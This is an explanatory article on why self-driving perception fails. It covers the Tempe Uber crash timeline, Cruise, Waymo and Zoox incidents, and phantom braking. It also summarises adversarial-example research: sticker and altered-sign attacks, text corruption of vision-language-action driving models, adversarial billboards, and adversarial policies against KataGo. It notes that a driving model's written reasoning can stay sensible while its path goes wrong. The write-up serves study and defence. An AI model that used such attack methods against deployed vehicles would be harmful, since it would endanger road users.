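The software often fails to give an unfamiliar object a low confidence score, which makes the object more dangerous. This happens partly because of how a classifier produces its scores.

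A typical classifier gives an object a raw score *z* for each class it knows. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^*z* for each class by the sum of e^*z* over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so the known classes share all of the probability.

Suppose the classes are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and an ordinary car gets raw scores of 8, 3 and 2. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 99.1 percent for vehicle, 0.7 percent for pedestrian and 0.2 percent for bicycle. Now suppose a sofa lying in the road gets 1, −4 and −5. The evidence for every class is much weaker, but softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the sofa also gets a 99.1 percent probability of being a vehicle. A real sofa might well produce scores that are closer together, but the formula doesn't guarantee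 this.

Developers can add an "other" class for objects that fit no existing category. This helps if the training data include suitable examples, but the car still has to predict what an object labeled "other" will do.

Developers can also check calibration by testing whether objects scored at 90 percent belong to the predicted class 90 percent of the time. But they have to run this check on recorded data, usually similar to the training data, so a good result doesn't show that the scores are reliable for a rare object such as a sofa in the road. Koopman says machine learning is inherently over-confident on rare cases. A wrong classification with a high score gives the car no signal to slow down or call for help. A later section covers methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs while driving.

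A classifier may also rely on a cue that merely tends to accompany an object. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently lacked rain and construction zones, so it included few people in yellow raincoats or work vests. According to Koopman, such a system can learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign. The shortcut would have worked well in fair weather, so fair-weather tests would not have exposed it. People can also exploit such cues by deliberately altering an object, as the next section describes.

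### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cabin camera.

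| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Forecast or event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | The operator looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and traveling along the left lane |
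| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
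| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel at 39 miles per hour |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 miles per hour, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The changing labels did more damage than any single wrong label. To forecast an object's path, the software combined its past positions with a typical goal for its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, that goal was to move along the lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, objects labeled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever a label changed, the software also discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or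 moving up the road.

Uber's car could have stopped without any emergency maneuver if its software had correctly predicted the woman's path as late as 2.5 seconds before impact. The software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, and it limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car traveling at 44 miles per hour stops in about 140 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in a little over two seconds.

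By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision by braking within its limits, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full allowed force at the permitted rate. The software then held back braking for one second, as it did in every emergency, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless maneuvers. No alert sounded when the delay began. Once it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because its design did not allow hard braking only to soften an unavoidable collision.

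The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while it was driving the car, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, this much simpler system would probably have saved her life.

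The operator was supposed to catch what the software missed. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's tablet, but its records contain no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak oversight and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

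An attentive driver would probably have seen the woman in time. A few nights later, a police officer driving toward the site at 5 miles per hour could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. An ordinary driver, going faster and not knowing where to look, would probably have had to be closer to see her, but half the officer's distance would have been about enough. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

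Pedestrians like the woman were not very rare, either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. More driving alone could not have solved the problem, because the software had no suitable way to represent such people.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, removed the delay before braking, and let braking force build up four times as fast. Six months after the crash, it ran newer software on the recorded sensor data. That version detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. The test is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure but weak evidence that the software would avoid a different one, because the engineers knew exactly what it had to detect.

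### A bus, a pole and a chain

Later failures involved different steps in the chain from sensors to steering. When a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023, the faulty step was prediction. According to Cruise's recall report, the car initially detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The bus slowed down directly ahead, in good view of the car, but the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report. Cummings gives a slightly different account of the error, in which the software miscalculated where the rear of the bus was.

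In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo reported that its perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", which presumably estimates the harm from hitting an object. It also reported that the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. A car needs such a score to avoid braking for every plastic bag, but a pole should score near the top. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog, asks how the error got through reviews, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and that pulling over exposed the fault.

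Utility poles are among the most common objects on American streets. Koopman would still call this incident an edge case, because he counts any mistake by an automated vehicle as one unless the equipment was defective. His definition usefully stops companies from excusing an incident as a freak event. But it makes "edge case" another word for "mistake", so calling a mistake an edge case doesn't explain why it happened.

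Waymo recalled its software in May 2025 after its cars hit barriers such as gates and chains 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, injuring no one. NHTSA had raised seven of the collisions, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. Waymo attributed them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded, but did not say which was at fault in each case. Detection may be the harder part with chains, because they are so thin that few laser pulses hit them, while gates are large and easy to measure.

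Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began asking about them. It released the final software update in November 2024 and finished installing it in late December, and the last of the 16 collisions happened between the release and the end of installation. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) opened the wider investigation with 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. By the end, NHTSA had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

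### Braking for things that are not there

Perception software can also detect a hazard that does not exist. Developers could make a car react to weaker evidence so that it misses fewer real obstacles, but it would then brake more often for imaginary ones. A needless stop can cause a crash when another vehicle is following closely.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) examined 7,632 hard-braking events in Cruise cars, some of them justified. NHTSA concluded that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. According to Cruise's recall, the software could mispredict the path of a road user close behind, lose sensor precision because that road user was so near, or react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Cruise filed the recall but disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, and told the agency that unexpected braking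 was much rarer in its cars than among human drivers. Both could be right, since a car can brake needlessly less often than people do and still do it where nobody expects it.

Zoox's robotaxis failed at prediction, braking hard to avoid collisions that were not going to happen. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of them with injuries, to this needless braking. It lists two typical triggers, a motorcyclist coming up fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk.

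Tesla drivers have reported a milder version in cars with driver assistance. They typically described the car slowing by 10 to 20 miles per hour at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody could do in an empty robotaxi.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows this trade-off in simulations of a last-resort brake. To avoid false alarms, the system generally waits for several sensor scans in a row to agree before it brakes. Uber's one-second delay was a much cruder version of the same compromise. When a vehicle ahead slowed down, the simulated system missed 75 of about 140,000 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, the system braked needlessly in 1.1 percent of harmless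 trials but missed 24 percent of the avoidable collisions.

The danger of a perception error also depends on where it occurs. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) made simulated software miss real cars or report phantom ones at an intersection. Interfering with the first car on the cross street multiplied the odds of an accident by about six. Interfering with the third car cut the odds to a quarter of normal, probably because of the particular speeds and positions in the simulation. Counting perception errors therefore gives only a rough idea of the danger.

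### What a human driver does with an unknown object

A human driver who sees a strange shape in the road can slow down, leave some room and look again without knowing what it is. Koopman calls this muddling through. It depends partly on a broad understanding of how the world works, which lets people reason beyond what they have seen, and partly on noticing that something feels wrong and reducing the risk while working out what to do. In Koopman's view, robotaxi companies have already conceded that their cars lack this common sense by employing remote assistants to supply it.

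Some people estimate the human advantage from traffic deaths. The United States has about one death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, which would make people around 100,000 times as reliable as a very good deep-learning model.

This arithmetic is doubtful. The figure of 100 decisions is a guess, and changing it to one or 10,000 would change the answer by a factor of 100. A more serious problem is that most bad decisions kill nobody. The human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one for every 25 million supposed decisions, which is 400 times the rate calculated from deaths. Many other mistakes don't cause a crash.

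The comparison also measures human drivers by deaths and the model by wrong answers. A car's software classifies the same object many times as the car approaches it, and one wrong label need not cause a crash. If Waymo's fleet were scored the way people are, it would have one fatal crash in about 27 billion decisions. That looks better than the human figure, but it would be weak evidence that Waymo's software understands strange objects better than people do.

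The individual cases are better evidence. It is hard to imagine an attentive driver steering slowly into a utility pole in plain sight, or forgetting every second or so which way a pedestrian had been walking. These failures suggest that people generalize better, at least when they are looking and can see clearly. But nobody has compared how attentive drivers and driverless cars handle the same large set of strange scenes. Crash totals don't show which generalizes better either. Waymo's cars have far fewer single-vehicle crashes than people do, but that may be because the cars never speed and can't get drunk or fall asleep.

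### More sensors and fewer labels

One remedy is to use several types of sensor, so that one can make up for another's weakness. Lidar supplies its own light, for example, so it should not register a shadow as an obstacle. Extra sensors help when a car fails to detect something, but much less when the software misinterprets what it has detected. The Tempe car had lidar, radar and cameras, none of which reported a fault, and the Cruise car had a good lidar view of the bus.

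Another approach is to detect obstacles without classifying them. An occupancy network divides the space around a car into small cells and estimates whether each one contains something solid, so it can detect a sofa in the road even if the software can't identify it as a sofa. According to TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, Tesla installed a more detailed occupancy network in February 2025 so that its cars would handle moving gate arms better. The update followed crashes involving a feature that drives a parked car to its owner. Carrier Management (2026) confirms that Tesla's updates targeted gates and that NHTSA closed its investigation because the incidents were infrequent and minor. The closure does not show how much the new network helped, because the updates also dealt with blocked cameras, snow and condensation.

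Detecting an object without identifying it isn't enough for the car to decide whether to brake, since an occupied cell could contain a plastic bag or a block of concrete. The car also needs to know where the object is going. Uber's software could already register an object it couldn't identify by labeling it "other", but it failed to remember that the woman in Tempe was moving.

### Making rare scenes and searching for failures

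Developers can also create rare scenes in simulation. Waymo has done this since February 2026 with a generative model that can produce driving scenes with tornadoes or elephants. This supplies examples that a fleet might never record, but someone still has to think of each rare object or event to include.

Video from ordinary drivers can get around that limit because it captures things nobody thought to ask for. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam recordings of road works in 17 American cities into simulated scenes and tested planning software on 2,201 of them. The software received the true positions of everything around the vehicle, so perception could not be the cause of any failure.

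The best purely learned planner scored 32.7 out of 100. A planner built on hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a hybrid that added rule-based safety checks to a learned planner scored 57.5. All of them struggled with the lane changes that road works required. The human drivers' routes scored above 90, partly because Ghosh and colleagues had kept only scenes where the human route scored that high. These were research planners that had learned from ordinary driving, so the scores are weak evidence about Waymo or Tesla. But they show that correct perception is not enough in an unfamiliar scene, and they give some support to companies' decisions to keep a separate layer of rules.

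A more systematic method is to have software search for conditions that make a car crash. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 meters, the estimate was typically off by about 2 meters along the road.

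Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, though by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.15 percent. Warner and colleagues then tried two search methods. The first trains an adversary by trial and error to choose position errors that lead to a collision, with a reward for choosing likely errors. It caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents each. But its collisions tended to follow a single pattern and relied on less likely errors.

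The second method generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, learns to produce more like them, and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more plausible. In four, the truck's brakes could not have prevented the collision. The other five were failures of the planner, and random testing had found no such failures.

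Both methods are designed to find failures, so these percentages are not crash rates. The methods let engineers study failures before anyone gets hurt. However, the search varied only the measured position of one vehicle that the truck had already detected. It could find a dangerous pattern of errors that no engineer had imagined, but it could not add a new object to the scene, such as a woman pushing a bicycle.

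## Adversarial examples and what they show about driving systems

The simulated truck did not crash once in 2,000 runs when its measurement errors were random, but it crashed in most runs when software chose the errors. Researchers can choose errors in images in the same way. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong where a human would not. These inputs have exposed faults in sign readers, end-to-end driving models and game-playing programs far stronger than any human. They are much weaker evidence of how often cars fail when nobody is attacking them.

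### The worst change of a given size

Suppose a model with parameters *θ* receives an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. Its loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a size limit *ε*:

maximize *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

If the model misclassifies an image *x* after a change *δ* is added to it, the altered image *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example. Researchers often measure the size of *δ* by the largest change it makes to any one value in the image. Each value in an ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so a limit of 1/255 of the full range lets the attacker move each value by one level, which is too little to see.

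The limit is meant to keep the right answer the same. Researchers usually apply it more loosely on the road. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, and a driver can see it, but the sign still plainly means stop.

Ordinary test scores measure a model's average error, whereas this definition concerns the worst error near one image. A model can therefore have a low average error and still have an adversarial example close to almost every image it gets right.

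### Many tiny changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every input with a negative weight by *ε*. All the changes push the score the same way, so it changes by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

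A color image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and *ε* is 1/255, each value shifts the score by about 0.00004, but together they shift it by 5.9. The ordinary car in the earlier softmax example had a raw score of 8 for vehicle and 3 for pedestrian. If these weights determine the gap between the two scores, an invisible change would turn a lead of 5 into a deficit of 0.9, and the model would label the car a pedestrian.

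The direction of the change matters far more than its size. If each value moves up or down by the same 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical total is *ε* × *m* × √*n*, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the total from the chosen change. The random total would have to be more than 300 times its typical size to close the gap of 5.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, using larger changes that still left the digits readable. A linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent got 99 percent of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4 percent of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training the network on random noise hardly helped. Training it on adversarial examples, a defense known as adversarial training, cut the error rate to 17.9 percent.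 However, this test used the same kind of attack the network had trained on, and the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4 percent.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a linear model must have adversarial examples if an image is farther from the true boundary between two classes than from the model's boundary. An image of a car can look nothing like a pedestrian to a human and still be close to the model's boundary between the two.

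The explanation assumes that deep networks are almost linear near a given image, although they are not linear overall. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks built from many linear pieces. The path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crossed many of those pieces, significantly more than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic still explains why a simple model with many inputs is easy to attack, but it explains at most part of why the networks used in cars are.

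### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns that are real but easily disrupted. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it still does even after whatever small change to the image would weaken that link most. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust. If most photographs of cats share some faint texture, a model will use the texture as readily as the ears to recognize cats, and an attacker can mislead it by changing the texture without touching the ears.

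In the main experiment, the researchers built a training set in which nearly every image appeared to a person to have the wrong label. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
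|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a model that learns what dogs visibly look like will get ordinary dogs wrong. The new model in the last row still got 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs right, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. The changes that people could not see must therefore have carried information about the classes.

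This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar fragile patterns. For the same reason, running several similar models together gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks and altered the digits to mislead only one of them. The group still got 87.9 percent of the digits wrong.

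Fragile patterns are probably not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some that do not exploit such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful, given that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from models trained on labeled images. Still, their results are hard to explain if adversarial examples are pure noise.

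The perception system that had trouble with people in yellow showed the same weakness more visibly, and it failed without an attacker.

People seem to be slightly sensitive to these patterns too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of faintly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered to look like a cat to a neural network somewhat more often than chance. This small bias in a forced choice is very different from confidently mistaking one object for another, as the networks do.

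### From image files to a real car

The first adversarial examples were image files that researchers fed directly into a model. It is harder to cause errors by altering a physical object, because a camera sees the object from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Some researchers concluded that attacks on real objects were not a practical threat.

Experiments with road signs soon weakened that view, though the systems they tested are now old. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues made research models misread stop signs by putting stickers on the signs. The researchers knew the models' internal workings, which a stranger attacking a passing car would not.

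In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-technology company Harman tested the sign reader of a production car without such access. They printed altered speed-limit signs, placed them around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometers per hour. About 40 percent of the altered signs fooled the sign reader, and those did so on almost every lap. The alterations were in shades of gray that could pass for wear or sun damage.

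The 40 percent applies only to signs that the researchers expected to work. They started with about 1,500 designs, kept roughly 100 that misled a different model from most camera angles, and picked the final signs by hand. They also counted an attack as successful if the sign reader froze for about a minute, but as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although a driver relying on the system would then have missed a speed limit.

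Morgulis and colleagues also describe work from the same year by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, who set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing its camera a pattern on a screen. They suggested that stickers on the road could create a false lane, but had not yet demonstrated this in real driving.

### Four cars on a parking roof

A test on one car cannot show whether an attack works on cars in general, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The four were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which four they tested or which results belonged to which car.

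Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, with one car doing both. The researchers recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from software. They made two versions of each attack, using two research models, and tried all six versions on each of the five sign-reading functions. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for the same attacks on unfamiliar research models.

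Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other four versions had no effect on that car's stop-sign reader, and none of the six affected its speed-limit reader. The results in the original papers poorly predicted which attacks would work. The two that succeeded came from papers reporting success rates of 18.9 and 46.1 percent. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 percent, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

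Three runs give little evidence about any single combination. An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 63 percent, and one that succeeds three times in a row could have a true rate as low as 37 percent. The overall result is firmer because it comes from 90 runs. The attacks failed in 84 of them, which is good evidence that they do not carry over easily from research models to commercial cars. But one car's stop-sign reader had a serious weakness, and the attack's designers did not need to know anything about its software to find it.

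The tests also took place only on sunny afternoons, with the cars driving at 5 miles per hour on an empty parking roof. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so they did not measure how the car would have driven. Any attentive driver would still have seen the stop sign despite the stickers.

### Why it matters that cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues also found that most of the cars keep signs in memory after losing sight of them. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if it were there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. A longer memory makes sense for signs, since a passing truck may block the view just before the car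 reaches one.

This memory makes a sign harder to hide but easier to fake. Suppose a car makes *n* independent checks for signs as it approaches and stores any sign it recognizes even once. An attack that hides a real sign with probability *p* on each check has to work every time, so its chance of success is *p*^*n*. An attack that creates a false sign with probability *p* on each check needs to work only once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

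| Number of looks | Hiding a sign, *p* = 0.9 | Faking a sign, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If the software has 20 chances to detect a sign, a sticker that hides the sign nine times out of ten will usually fail, because the software will probably detect the sign at least once. For the same reason, a false sign that the software recognizes only one time in ten will usually be detected, and a car that acted on that detection might brake unnecessarily.

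The faster a car drives, the fewer looks it gets at a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 miles per hour, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. If each look lasts about a second, the cars on the parking roof had around 20 chances to recognize a sign, while a car on an ordinary street would have around four. The slow test may have made signs seem harder to hide than they would be in traffic.

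A real car's looks at a sign are also correlated, because each one shows the same sign in nearly the same light. If the software misses the sign once, it will probably miss it again a moment later. This makes it easier to hide a sign, and harder to fake one, than the formulas suggest.

Wang and colleagues reassessed the published attacks using a more detailed version of the formulas, measuring success at different distances. One attack hid a stop sign from a research model in an average of 87 percent of video frames, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 45 percent. For another attack, the corresponding figures were 57 and 7 percent. These calculations also treat the looks as independent, so they probably overstate the drop.

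Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on real cars. Their own results give this only limited support, because the one car without such a memory resisted every attack and the car whose stop-sign reader failed had one. Differences in how the companies built and trained their sign readers may matter at least as much.

None of the four cars was a robotaxi. If a robotaxi's stored map includes permanent stop signs, the car has another source of information about a sign that its cameras miss. The map gives less protection against a false temporary sign, because it isn't expected to include temporary signs.

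### Driving models that use language

Some newer end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, take in text along with camera images. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are of this type. They produce a path and a short piece of written reasoning, such as a plan to slow down for the car ahead. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors in the input text affect these models. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and altered individual characters, but kept the meaning recognizable and left the images alone.

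The study's most realistic test used 50 clips in a simulator, where each path the model chose affected what it saw next. The software corrupted the text at random at every step, without searching for a version that would push the car off course. The corrupted text pushed the car off course in 72 percent of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48 percent with Alpamayo 1.5, which had additional training by reinforcement learning.

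"Off course" here means that for several steps in a row, the car was farther from the correct position than with clean text, by more than a set margin. A car can go off course without crashing, and with Alpamayo 1, successful corruptions added only three or four collisions. Simulator results also vary somewhat from run to run even with clean text, so some of the 72 percent may be ordinary variation.

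The errors also changed the written reasoning, but those changes were only weakly connected to changes in the path. Either one could change a lot while the other hardly changed. In a separate test on single scenes with Alpamayo 1, the researchers tried up to 100 corruptions per scene and kept those that worked. The rate of predicted collisions fell by 0.9 percentage points when a corruption changed the reasoning, but rose by 5.8 points, to 15.6 percent, when it changed the path.

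This weak connection is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise such a car by reading its explanations, which are appealing because end-to-end systems are hard to diagnose. If the path can go wrong while the explanation stays the same, a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the path is safe.

Clearly written malicious instructions had surprisingly little effect on the models. Alpamayo 1's path error was slightly lower with these instructions than with neutral text. Misspelling affected the model more than hostile content did.

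A simple filter cut the overall success rate of attacks on the reasoning from 84 to 43 percent, with almost no delay. It converted the text to lower case, removed stray symbols and matched misspelled words to a small vocabulary. Shorter text was also safer. In the single-scene test, corruptions changed Alpamayo 1's path in 53 percent of scenes when the text was 51 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but in 15 percent when it was 12 tokens long. Neither measure would stop an attack through the images, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the filter might get around it.

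An attacker would also need a way to alter the text. The researchers suggest that errors could enter through speech recognition, which is plausible if passengers give the car spoken instructions. A fixed prompt written by the manufacturer would be much harder to corrupt.

Camera images are easier to tamper with, since anyone can put up a poster. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed altered advertisements on a simulated bus shelter and a highway billboard. They tested three research models that use language and rely only on cameras. The bus shelter advertisement was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian was crossing, and the billboard advertisement was meant to make it recommend turning right, toward a concrete barrier.

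The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 percent of the sampled frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 percent normally. Their errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, or three to four seconds, so a car that waited for a second frame to confirm the first would have made the same mistake. These were research models in a simulator, without lidar or a separate safety layer, so the percentages do not apply directly to a Waymo or a Tesla.

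Having other sensors does not guarantee safety either. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) interfered with only the camera images of two end-to-end models in simulation, not their other sensors. The driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99 percent. The test used a single route of about 1.1 kilometers. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image changes too small to see also degraded the driving of several end-to-end models.

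Sahu and colleagues propose a detector that compares the overlapping views of neighboring cameras, and each view with the one just before it, because an attack is likely to make these views inconsistent. A car that detected an attack could stop safely. However, the detector was trained on examples of the three attacks in the study, so it may do worse against a new one.

### Go programs with a hidden weakness

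These errors may persist even as models improve. The best programs for the board game Go are far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversarial program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

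The attacking program was so weak at Go that even amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attack won 72 percent of games.

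KataGo's developer then trained it on positions that showed the trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this stopped the original attack completely. But when they trained the attacking program further against the improved KataGo, its success rate rose from zero to 92 percent. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one, and training it took 8 percent of the computing power used for the defense.

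Two other defenses failed. The first alternated between attack and defense for nine rounds so that KataGo would train on many variations. A newly trained attack then won 81 percent of games, using less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which also lost to attacks using rings of stones. Amateurs easily learn to deal with these shapes, but KataGo seemed to learn each variation separately rather than the general idea.

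Go is a favorable setting for defending an AI system because the rules are fixed, the attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo has complete information about the board. If high average skill and extra training could not remove the weakness there, it would be unwise to assume that they will on the road. A company that retrains its cars after a collision with a chain should also check that they can avoid chains unlike that one.

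The comparison is limited because a Go opponent chooses every second move and can steer the game toward a weakness, while most road users are trying to avoid a collision. KataGo's weakness had little effect on its results against ordinary opponents. A car could likewise have a serious weakness that seldom shows up in normal driving.

### Errors that exist and errors that happen

Adversarial examples prove that a model can make a serious mistake on an input very close to one it gets right, but not that such mistakes are common in ordinary driving. In the linear example, a chosen change had nearly 400 times the effect of a random one of the same size. A method that searches for the worst case will find errors that might not occur by chance in millions of miles of driving.

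Natural changes such as rain, shadows, dirt and faded paint, however, affect many pixels together, so their effects do not cancel out as neatly as those of random noise. They are therefore more likely to cause an error than the calculation suggests, but much less likely than a change designed to cause one. How much less likely is still unknown, and adversarial tests alone cannot determine it.

*ReasonBreak* is a partial exception, because its 50-clip test used random corruptions. If random misspellings can send a model off course and its text often contains them, it is likely to go off course without an attacker. The result is therefore more worrying for everyday reliability than the billboard experiment.

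None of these tests took place in public traffic, so they give no estimate of how often anyone attacks a car on the road. The crashes in Phoenix, Tempe and San Francisco happened without an attacker.

A good record in ordinary traffic is very weak evidence that a driving system would withstand a deliberate attack. The rule of three does not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the place and time and repeat whatever works.

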